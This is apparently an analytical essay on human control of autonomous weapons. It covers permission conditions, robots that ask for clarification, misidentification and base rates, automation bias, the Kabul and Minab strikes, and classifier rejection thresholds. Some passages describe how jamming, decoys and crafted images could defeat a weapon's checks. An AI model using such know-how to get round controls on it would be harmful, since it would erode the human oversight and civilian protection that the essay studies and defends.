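The strike is better evidence of what happens without a cancel command. A pilot watching live video might have seen people sheltering near the station and turned the drone away. But a pilot ordered to hit a petrol station in a city might have gone ahead despite seeing them.

### Conditions approved before launch

When nobody can reach a weapon after launch, every limit on it must already be in its software. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a way to write such limits in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A weapon's "permission state", in his terms, is the set of actions its software may carry out without new human input. For each action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking, developers would state the conditions that must be met. These might cover sensor health, the target's identity, the accuracy of the weapon's position and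 its distance from protected sites. Lawyers and commanders would review the conditions before anyone used the weapon.

Writing down the conditions of a command can reveal gaps in it. If a drone ordered to "attack armour" destroys an armoured ambulance, a tester cannot tell whether it obeyed correctly, but could check its compliance with an order to attack only tracked vehicles with a gun turret, inside area A and before 06:40. This works only for conditions that the weapon can measure. "No civilians nearby" is a sensible condition, but a camera cannot confirm it because it cannot detect people sheltering in a cellar.

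Oktenli is mainly concerned with what happens when a condition fails and is then met again. Suppose a drone may attack only while its position error is below 20 metres, and interference makes the error swing between 19 and 21. Its permission to attack would switch on and off repeatedly, and an enemy could exploit this with short bursts of jamming. Oktenli wants the weapon to lose the permission at once but regain it slowly. To regain it, the drone might have to keep its position error below 20 metres for ten seconds, or the operator might have to confirm the order. The restored permission would also lapse if the target track or the software version changed before the attack.

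He considers the objection that an enemy could then protect its forces by jamming continuously. He replies that giving a weapon full permission to attack under jamming "simply converts uncertainty into permission", and that a weapon which may not attack can still navigate, follow a target or relay data. This only partly answers the objection, because the target still survives. His point about uncertainty is strongest where civilians are present.

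Oktenli describes no trial of the scheme but shows that American rules already require most of its parts, including tests against adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. The Pentagon's manual for testing autonomous systems also calls for electronic attacks and deliberately misleading inputs. Testers would therefore mainly need to record when a weapon's permission to attack changed during tests they already have to run.

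Limits on area and time are the simplest conditions, because the weapon needs only a map, a clock and its position to apply them. They also reduce the number of things it can mistake for a target. A drone that misclassifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target will make at least one such mistake on about 4% of flights if it scans 40 vehicles in a small area, and on about 63% if it scans 1,000 over a wide area (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

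These limits protect civilians only when few of them are in the area. The operators in Zaporizhzhia reportedly narrowed the drone's destination to a single petrol station, but the station was in a city.

### Why no list of exceptions is complete

A commander can add exceptions for hospitals, buses and surrendering soldiers, but the weapon will eventually encounter something that nobody listed. In 2022 Ukrainian farmers used tractors to tow away abandoned Russian tanks. If a drone had been ordered to attack tanks and spare tractors, those instructions would have conflicted when it encountered a tractor towing a tank. A commander who foresaw this could have excluded vehicles under tow, but the drone would then also have spared damaged tanks that soldiers were recovering for repair.

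Each new exception can create new cases that need a ruling. An exception may also depend on something the weapon cannot detect, such as whether a driver is a farmer or a soldier. An enemy who learns that a weapon spares vehicles under tow has an incentive to attach tow ropes to its own vehicles.

Designers can instead list what the weapon may attack and forbid everything else, which is safer because the weapon won't attack objects that nobody thought of. But the permitted descriptions have the same problem on a smaller scale, since an abandoned tank behind a tractor still looks like a tank. A complete list would have to describe every situation in which an attack was right, including the purpose of the order.

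Software that learns from examples can handle cases that nobody wrote down because it applies patterns from its training. This also makes it harder to approve in advance, because a reviewer cannot read the rule it will follow and nobody can fully predict its response to, for example, a towed tank.

Human supervision partly makes up for incomplete lists, because an operator who sees the tractor can cancel the attack. The weapon can also be designed to detect when its orders do not determine what it should do, and then request instructions.

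### Robots that ask

A robot needs a rule for when to ask for clarification, because one that asks about everything is useless. Researchers have worked on this mainly for unarmed robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *SayCan*, an early system, scored each possible action by combining its estimated relevance to the instruction with its estimated chance of success in the current surroundings. This method picks the highest-scoring action but does not detect when another scores almost as well.

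In 2023 Allen Ren and his colleagues introduced KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to set how sure a robot must be before it acts without help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how KnowNo works. A language model scores the possible actions, and the robot keeps those that pass a threshold. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks for help if several do.

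The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of situations for which people have recorded the correct action. In the standard version of the method, the developers take the probability the model assigned to the correct action in each situation, subtract it from 1, and sort the results from smallest to largest. With *n* situations and an allowed error rate α, the threshold *q* is the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

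With 99 calibration situations and an allowed error rate of 10 per cent, *q* is the 90th smallest result. If that result is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the table. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl to use. If there is only a plastic bowl and the model gives it 0.95, the robot goes ahead.

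If new situations resemble the calibration set, the method guarantees that the actions it keeps will include the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time, on average. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model makes the robot ask more often.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) found that vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, were so overconfident that the robot asked for help too much. An overconfident model may give a wrong action a probability of 0.98 and the right one 0.01. The threshold for keeping an action then has to be low enough to include the right one, which can leave the robot with several actions to ask about. To reduce this, the model first listed what the person might have meant, for example the left or the right hole for a block, and estimated how likely each meaning was. It then scored the robot's actions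 under each meaning. The robot asked less often, and the correct action was still usually among those it kept.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by training the language model further with the conformal rule in mind. The paper reports substantially lower help rates (the share of steps at which the robot needs a person) than with other training methods. It also tests the system on physical robots, with tasks and surroundings that differ from those used in training and calibration. The results are encouraging for ordinary robots, but an unfamiliar room is an easier test than an opponent who is trying to deceive the robot.

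An enemy who changes camouflage or builds decoys creates situations unlike the calibration set, so the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee is also only an average, so a drone could keep the correct action among its options in 90 per cent of cases overall and still fail nearly every time a bus stops beside a tank. If the correct action is missing, the only option left may be a wrong one, and the drone would then attack without asking. The options must also include holding fire, or the drone could only ask which target to attack.

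Demanding greater certainty makes the drone ask more often. An allowed error rate of one in 1,000 also requires at least 999 calibration situations, because with fewer, the rule keeps every action as a candidate and so the drone always asks. An operator who needs ten seconds for each question would quickly fall behind when supervising several drones.

The operator cannot always answer the drone's questions. An operator can explain what "armour" was supposed to cover, but may be no better than the drone at identifying a blurred shape. The survey mentions work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks, which could help a drone send only the questions a person can answer. When the doubt is about the object rather than the order, the drone may need to hold fire without asking.

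### When nobody can answer

KnowNo's guarantee of success assumes that a person answers its request for help. If the link is down, the drone has a shortlist of actions but nobody to choose one. It could take the action with the highest score, but it would be no more reliable than a drone that never asked. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* notes that the American competition calls for drones that work where connections are limited, and there they will often be unable to ask for help.

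Some questions can be put to the operator before launch. Software could run the order through simulated flights and show the operator the cases it does not settle, such as an armoured ambulance or a tank under tow. The operator would have minutes to answer instead of seconds, and the answers would already be on board if the link failed. This would help clarify the order, but a simulation includes only the cases that its designers, or the software that generates them, have produced.

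For anything else, the drone can treat the lack of an answer as a refusal and not attack the object. An enemy with a jammer could protect a target whenever the order was unclear, so commanders would have a reason to write clearer orders. The American directive has a similar default, although a drone without an antenna can only break off the attack.

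## When civilians are misidentified as targets

Even when an order is complete, the weapon still has to match it to what its sensors detect. A drone ordered to attack only tracked vehicles with a gun turret may dive on a combine harvester if its software classifies the harvester as a tank. This is misidentification, which means classifying a person or object wrongly, here mainly a civilian as a lawful target. Because the order is clear, a drone designed to ask for help with unclear orders will not do so. The attack stops only if an operator doubts the classification and cancels the attack.

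### How image recognition goes wrong

Most weapons that recognise targets by camera use a neural network, which is software trained on labelled pictures to match patterns of pixels to labels. In each new image, it marks the objects it finds and gives each one a label and a score. The score reflects how closely the object resembles the training pictures and does not indicate whether an attack would be lawful.

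Some civilian vehicles are misidentified because they look like military ones. Armies buy ordinary lorries and pickups, so a military and a civilian vehicle may be the same model, and distance hides any other differences. If a camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 30 degrees, a five-metre car seen from the side spans about 18 pixels at one kilometre and 72 at 250 metres. At 18 pixels, a roof rack and a machine gun can look alike. Rain, dust and darkness remove more detail, but the software may still label the vehicle.

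Enemy deception can also put civilians at risk. A decoy tank draws an attack, which endangers civilians if soldiers have put the decoy beside a house. Camouflage hides real tanks, and a commander may respond by accepting weaker matches, which will include more civilian vehicles. Even without deception, software that learned from pictures of summer fields may do badly in snow. Crews in Ukraine weld cages onto their tanks to protect against drones. If developers add pictures of caged tanks to the training set, the software may become more likely to mistake an ambulance with a similar cage for a tank.

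Weapons that fly to a stored location rely more on records than on a live picture, and those records can be years out of date.

The remaining errors concern people's status, so better cameras would not fix them. The crew of a tank may have agreed by radio to surrender. A pickup that carried fighters in the morning may carry a family in the afternoon. In both cases, the attack would be wrong even if the software labelled the vehicle correctly.

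*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack of this kind in Syria in 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses software to find people and vehicles in surveillance video, detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he told the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was to treat it as hostile.

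### Error rates and base rates

Few measured error rates for fielded weapons are public. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Current versions may be much better. The Air Force Times article also quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says automatic targeting still captures less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them.

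Neither figure measures the share of civilian objects that the software classes as targets, which is the number that matters most to civilians. Shabibi looked instead at civilian harm from strikes in Somalia, where the United States introduced Maven in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is weak evidence that the software caused the increase, because the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the military still keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

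Suppose a drone scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. Its software flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and 3 per cent of the civilian ones, which comes to 19 military vehicles and about 29 civilian ones. Because civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones, about three in five flagged vehicles are civilian, even though the software classifies about 97 per cent of all the vehicles correctly.

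In general, let *p* be the share of vehicles that are military, *s* the share of military vehicles the software flags, and *f* the share of civilian vehicles it flags. The civilian share of the flagged vehicles is then (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*]. With the same software and a different mix of traffic, the result changes completely:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
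|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 29 | 61% |
| 200 | 190 | 24 | 11% |
| 500 | 475 | 15 | 3% |

A manufacturer that tests its software on equal numbers of tanks and buses could truthfully report that 97 per cent of the vehicles the software flagged were military. On a road with ordinary traffic, most of the vehicles the same software flagged would be civilian.

The operator is supposed to catch these errors. In the first row, an operator who catches 80 per cent of them leaves about 6 wrong attacks alongside the 19 correct ones. An operator who catches 20 per cent leaves about 24, so more than half of all attacks hit civilians. The example also assumes that the operator never cancels a correct attack.

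### Why the operator often agrees with the machine

The operator usually sees the drone's own camera picture with the software's label on it, and so tends to make the same mistakes as the software. If a bus looks like an army lorry to the software in that picture, it is likely to look like one to the operator too.

Suppose that in 20 of the example's 29 errors the picture itself is misleading, and the operator catches only 10 per cent of them. In the other 9, the software has made a mistake that any person would notice, such as labelling a haystack as a tank on a clear day, and the operator catches 90 per cent. The operator then catches about 10 of the 29 errors and misses 19. In a test that used only clear pictures, the same operator would have caught about 90 per cent of the errors.

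The label also affects how people interpret what they see. Army researchers blamed automation bias after a Patriot crew shot down a British jet in 2003, and psychologists have measured this bias in experiments.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported a study in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that prompted them to act, and the rest had only the gauges, which were always correct. The aid was usually right, but a few times it missed an event or recommended the wrong action. When it missed an event, students with the aid responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it in about two cases out of three, even though the gauges contradicted it.

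Colin Holbrook and his colleagues at the University of California, Merced, used a task closer to a drone operator's. In their 2024 paper, volunteers saw a quick series of pictures, each with a symbol for enemy or ally. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and volunteers decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Some deference was reasonable, because they knew their memory might be wrong. But an operator looking at a blurred vehicle is also unsure, and lacks the volunteers' advantage of deciding before hearing the machine's answer.

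Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the system as highly competent. These results suggest that a short course on an autonomous weapon that includes its test scores could make operators worse at catching its errors.

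These participants were students and members of the public with nothing at stake, so the percentages probably do not apply to soldiers. Part of the Patriot crews' training, however, had taught them to trust the system.

A designer can reduce the bias by asking the operator to classify the object in the picture before the label appears. This takes seconds that the operator of a diving drone may not have. It also helps only with mistakes a person can see in the picture, so the operator needs other evidence for the 20 misleading pictures in the example.

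### Petrov's other evidence

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow. The computers reported that satellites had detected the launch of an American missile, followed by four more, and rated the data as highly reliable. Petrov reported a false alarm. It turned out that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false detections.

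Petrov could not have known this from the display. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that the warning system was new and that ground radar showed nothing. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, an article by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, uses the case to argue that people need a way to override autonomous weapons. They stress that Petrov acted on information the computer did not have, and that he could lawfully have passed the warning on.

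Jensen and Sharp write that his decision averted nuclear war. This may overstate its effect, because Russia told the United Nations in 2006 that Soviet leaders would never have considered launching on evidence from a single system. Either way, the safeguard was a second source of evidence that did not share the satellites' fault.

Suppose a second system, with the same error rates, must also flag a vehicle before the drone attacks. If its errors are independent of the first system's, the two together flag about one of the 980 civilian vehicles (980 × 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.9) and 18 of the 20 military ones. If it makes exactly the same errors, both systems flag the same 29 civilian vehicles. A second drone with the same software and a similar view would make nearly the same errors. Errors by soldiers who can see the road from the ground, or in an aid agency's list of its vehicles, are more likely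 to be independent.

Jensen and Sharp also expect people to hesitate more as machines become more accurate, because they will fear that their own judgement is wrong. They want states to encourage justified overrides and to hold people responsible for unjustified ones. But holding people responsible for unjustified overrides could discourage justified ones, because an operator who has to defend a cancellation but never a failure to cancel is safer doing nothing. For an attack drone, a mistaken cancellation usually means only that a target is missed, so commanders would do better not to punish such honest mistakes.

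### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in the courtyard of a house in the city. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The weapon was not autonomous, but the people who chose the target and fired relied on an aerial picture and a label for the target, as the supervisor of an autonomous drone does.

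General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led US Central Command, gave the military's account on 17 September. Intelligence had warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of the strike, observers saw a white Corolla at a building they associated with the Islamic State. They followed it for about eight hours, with up to six drones, and watched men load and unload packages, which they took for explosives. New York Times reporters found that Ahmadi had been driving colleagues around and carrying containers of water home.

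Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and reported that November that he had found no violation of law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, failures of communication, and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss unless an observer was looking for one.

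| When | What people saw or learned |
|---|---|
| Morning | A white Corolla at a suspect building |
| Next eight hours | Stops around the city, and packages that observers took for explosives |
| Two minutes before launch | A child, visible on the video, whom the crew did not notice |
| Seconds before impact | According to CNN, a CIA warning that civilians, possibly children, were there |
| Minutes after impact | According to military records, analysts reported possible civilian casualties |

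A cancel command could have prevented these deaths during almost all of the last two minutes. Two minutes is more than ten times what the hypothetical operator in the earlier time budget needs. Before launch, the crew could have held fire. After launch, they could probably still have diverted the Hellfire by moving the laser spot that guides it, but a warning seconds before impact would have been too late. The strike team had plenty of time to cancel, but nobody on it believed there was a reason to.

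Eight hours of surveillance by six drones did not correct the mistake because every hour added more of the same evidence. Each package a man loaded into the boot fitted the theory that the car carried a bomb. A call to the aid group might have corrected the mistake. Said recommended two measures that would bring in people who had not spent the day watching one car. He said a separate team should challenge the assumptions behind such a strike before it goes ahead, and strike teams should share information better with those who support them.

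Cancelling would also have left the suspicion in place. If the crew had held fire because of the child, they would probably have gone on following the Toyota and attacked it once the courtyard looked empty.

### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials wanted to withhold it until after the elections. The known findings come from officials who spoke anonymously.

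The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that the building gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noted the changes in writing in 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the analyst used a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

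The old label then went into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources for planners and commanders. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day.

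Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if that is true, the staff could still have relied on the software too much, like the students in the flight simulator who stopped responding to events that the aid did not announce.

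Over-reliance on Maven was one of several causes. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites sources who say that databases contained warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency". On this account, people overrode a correct warning, which is the opposite of automation bias. This fits the officials' own description of an accumulation of smaller decisions under pressure to finish the target list.

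In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had directed it at the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). The same article mentions intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry mentioned an uncorrected entry for a military compound but not a commander.

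There were a few chances to cancel the strike that morning. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers heard bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 and phoned parents to collect their children. The mission puts the strike between 10:30 and 11:30, so parents were coming and going shortly before it. Controllers can redirect a current Tomahawk in flight, and one with a camera can send back a picture. But the missiles were flying to the building on the target list, so their flight data would have given a controller no reason to intervene. There is no public evidence that anyone was watching live images of the school.

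There was also an interval between the two hits, which the mission calls brief. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), published by the activist outlet YAC News, quotes the mission's report that the first missile struck the lower floor and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved in the meantime. A photo caption in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* gives the interval as 40 minutes, but this is weaker evidence. If the caption were right, the second missile could have been nearly 600 kilometres away when the first hit, and a controller would have had ample time to redirect it.

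Even so, the controller would have had to learn that the building was a school. The Associated Press reports that the military needed time to verify Iran's claims, and the Los Angeles Times writes that some Pentagon staff knew of American responsibility within hours. A cancel command that depended on either channel would have come too late. Cancellation would have been useful before the launch, when a planner could have looked at a recent satellite picture and removed the building from the target list.

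### What a cancellation leaves in place

If someone had diverted both missiles, the database would still have listed the school as a naval facility, and planners could have put it back on the target list the next day.

With an autonomous drone the same thing can happen within seconds. If the software mistakes a bus for a lorry, it will make the same mistake on the next pass. Suppose the drone selects the bus three times, and each time the operator has an 80 per cent chance of catching the mistake. The bus survives all three selections only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and ten selections only about one time in nine. The real odds are better, because an operator who has recognised the bus once will probably recognise it again. They get worse if another operator has taken over, or if the drone loses its link before its next pass.

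One remedy is a no-strike memory. When the operator cancels an attack because of a misidentification, the weapon records the object and may not attack it again until someone deliberately lifts the ban. This is easy for a building, because the weapon needs only the coordinates and a radius. It is harder for a moving vehicle. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour can be 830 metres away after a minute, so a circle that is sure to contain it covers about 2 square kilometres, and about 55 after five minutes. The weapon would have to keep the bus in view or recognise it by its appearance, which relies on the same software that misidentified it. A simpler rule is to ban attacks on the whole class of vehicle in that area, though some army lorries will then escape.

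Military no-strike lists record hospitals, schools and other protected sites, but they can fail to protect those sites if they are out of date. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that staff cuts then stopped his office's work on updating it. The database that held the wrong label for the Minab school is also the national store for no-strike lists, so checking the label against those lists would have relied on the same set of records. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. It may not help when all the records in the system are consistent but wrong. Some targeting experts suggest comparing targets with public maps,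 which would add evidence from outside the system.

Other weapons with the same software will make the same mistake, and cancelling one drone's attack does not stop them. A fleet-wide suspension would order every drone to stop attacking a class of target, or all targets, until someone has examined the fault. Commanders need not wait for deaths before ordering it, because every cancellation for misidentification is a report of an error. In the illustrative example, three in five flagged vehicles are civilian. A rule that suspended the software after three confirmed errors would therefore take effect after about five selections, and nobody would have died from those errors if operators had caught all three.

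In other fields, operators routinely suspend a system after an accident. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road within weeks of the San Francisco accident in 2023. American commanders seem to have no comparable duty. In the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. He adds that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so one weakness in the system could affect many attacks. Cohen's sources say that Central Command shared what investigators had learned from the people involved in the Minab strike with only a handful of officers, while other commanders went on launching strikes against Iran.

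Suspending a whole fleet puts an army at a disadvantage. If an army suspends all its drones whenever three attacks go wrong, the enemy has an incentive to stage mistakes, for instance by disguising army lorries as buses. Limiting the suspension to one class of target and one district reduces that incentive. The suspension order also has to reach the drones, and those without a link will keep running the faulty software. A permission to attack that expired unless renewed, like the one Zittrain proposed for stolen weapons, would eventually stop those drones too, but it would also let an enemy disarm the whole fleet by jamming the renewals.

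## Weapons that stop themselves when they are unsure

A suspension order works only if the drone has a link and someone has noticed a mistake. Designers can also let the weapon trigger its own fallback behaviour. It might hold fire when its software gives an identification a low score, or when the camera picture looks unlike the training data. A separate, simpler program can take control when the weapon is about to break a fixed limit, such as the edge of its permitted area. These checks do not need a human reply, as a drone does when it asks about an unclear order.

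### When a classifier should decline to answer

A classifier is software that assigns a label to an input. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when it should decline to give one. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label and *c* for declining. If the most likely label has probability *p*, giving that label has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the classifier should decline whenever *p* is at most 1 − *c*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this rule for any number of labels.

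With two labels, combatant and civilian, and a rejection cost of *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers "combatant" when the probability that the target is a combatant is above 0.8, answers "civilian" when it is below 0.2, and declines to answer in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same cost to show that the classifier does not need an exact probability. It only has to be right about which side of each threshold the probability falls on, so 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "combatant".

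A weapon holds fire whether its software labels something "civilian" or declines to label it, so the only limit that matters is the upper one, above which it attacks, unless the weapon can pass doubtful cases to an operator. Passing on only those cases would save the operator's time, but the operator would never see the mistakes to which the software gave high scores.

This version of the rule treats every wrong label as equally bad, whereas killing a civilian is much worse than sparing a soldier. Let *G* be the value of a correct attack, *L* the harm of a wrong one and *M* the harm of leaving a real target alone. Attacking is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and holding fire is worth −*pM*. The weapon should therefore attack only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G* + *M*). With invented values, this gives the following thresholds:

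| Weapon | Correct attack (*G*) | Wrong attack (*L*) | Missed target (*M*) | Attack only above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hunting lorries | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90.9% |
| The same drone, with civilian harm weighted ten times more | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Ship's gun facing a possible missile | 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 66.2% |

The gun's threshold is much lower because the ship may be lost if the gun holds fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they faced a similar choice. Giving ten times more weight to civilian harm raises the drone's threshold by only eight points, but the share of wrong attacks it tolerates at the threshold falls from one in 11 to one in 101.

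High thresholds are also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one high-scoring identification in 100 is wrong, testers need about 300 correct ones in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and about 3,000 for one in 1,000. They must also test in conditions like those where the army will use the weapon.

The larger difficulty is that *p* has to be an accurate probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to research cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. A neural network's score is only an estimate, and it can be far too high on a road with few military vehicles.

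### Confident mistakes

A confidence threshold stops an attack only when the software's confidence score is too low, so it does not prevent misidentifications made with high confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the software flagged 29 civilian vehicles as military. If it scored 20 of them below the threshold, the drone would hold fire on those and attack the other nine. An operator would also be least likely to stop those nine attacks, because a score of 99 per cent beside the label would strengthen automation bias.

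The number of confident mistakes depends on whether the software is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the labels it scores at 80 per cent are right, and so on for other scores. Good calibration on a clear day may not last. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on civilian satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model using clear pictures, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test pictures in five grades of severity. The average accuracy fell as follows:

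| Change to the pictures | Clear | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

On degraded pictures, the models' confidence fell less than their accuracy, so almost every model became overconfident. Models pre-trained on satellite or aerial pictures gave wrong answers with more than 90 per cent confidence at least 14 per cent of the time on average, compared with at least 6 per cent for models pre-trained on ordinary photographs. The models pre-trained on overhead pictures were the riskier choice here, although a military buyer would probably prefer them.

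Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether a model could avoid errors by withholding its least confident answers, and found that it still made the errors it was confident about. Under the heaviest cloud, withholding the least confident tenth of answers could raise accuracy only from 15 to about 17 per cent, even if every withheld answer were wrong.

Models' calibration on clear pictures did not predict their calibration under grade 3 cloud. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Two common remedies, rescaling the scores and averaging five classifiers, did not fix the calibration problem. A third, using a different type of classifier, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

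The conditions were simulated, and the heaviest cloud covers the whole scene, so a person could not have classified it either. But the result is still a problem for confidence thresholds, because the score should drop when the picture shows nothing. One explanation, from *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), is that models often rely on fine detail as a shortcut. Changed conditions alter that detail first, so a model may classify a vehicle by image noise instead of its shape.

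Newer image models may be less prone to overconfidence when pictures are poor. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent models with three older ones, mostly on everyday photographs. Worse pictures raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations, but the recent models were underconfident on familiar pictures, so their calibration improved as the pictures got worse. A developer who saw the underconfidence on clear pictures would be tempted to correct it, but that would remove the margin against overconfidence on worse ones. For one recent model, EVA, the correction worsened calibration under severe corruption. The findings transferred poorly to medical images, so they may not hold for tanks seen from above.

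### Pictures unlike the training data

A drone trained on tanks, lorries and buses may encounter a combine harvester. If its classifier has to choose one of its existing labels, it will mislabel the harvester. Researchers therefore add a detector that scores how closely an image resembles the training data, and the weapon can hold fire when that score is too low.

According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), object-recognition software can fail on an unknown object by giving it a known label with a score above the software's threshold, or by ignoring it. A drone that labels the harvester a tank may attack it. If the drone ignores a trailer full of farm workers beside a real tank, it will attack the tank without taking the workers into account.

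An older method rejects any object whose probability falls below a threshold, on the assumption that unknown objects get low probabilities. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives two reasons why this can fail. Unknown objects vary enormously, and people can construct images that wrongly get a high score from a model. An enemy who wants a drone to waste its warhead on a decoy has a reason to construct such images.

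Many better methods for detecting unfamiliar objects exist, but none is reliably the best. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 of them on 56 versions of one image-recognition network that differed only in how developers had trained them. The results depended on the combination of method and training. Detection improved as the network's accuracy on familiar pictures rose to about 76 per cent, the level of the standard version, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. An army therefore cannot assume that the most accurate software is also the best at detecting unfamiliar objects.

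Unknown objects are especially hard to detect when they resemble known ones, as a harvester at a distance may resemble a tank. In *Known Meets Unknown* (2025), the uncertainty scores of known and unknown objects overlapped in such cases, so no threshold could separate them cleanly. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) deals with lookalikes that also receive high confidence, so that a single threshold accepts them.

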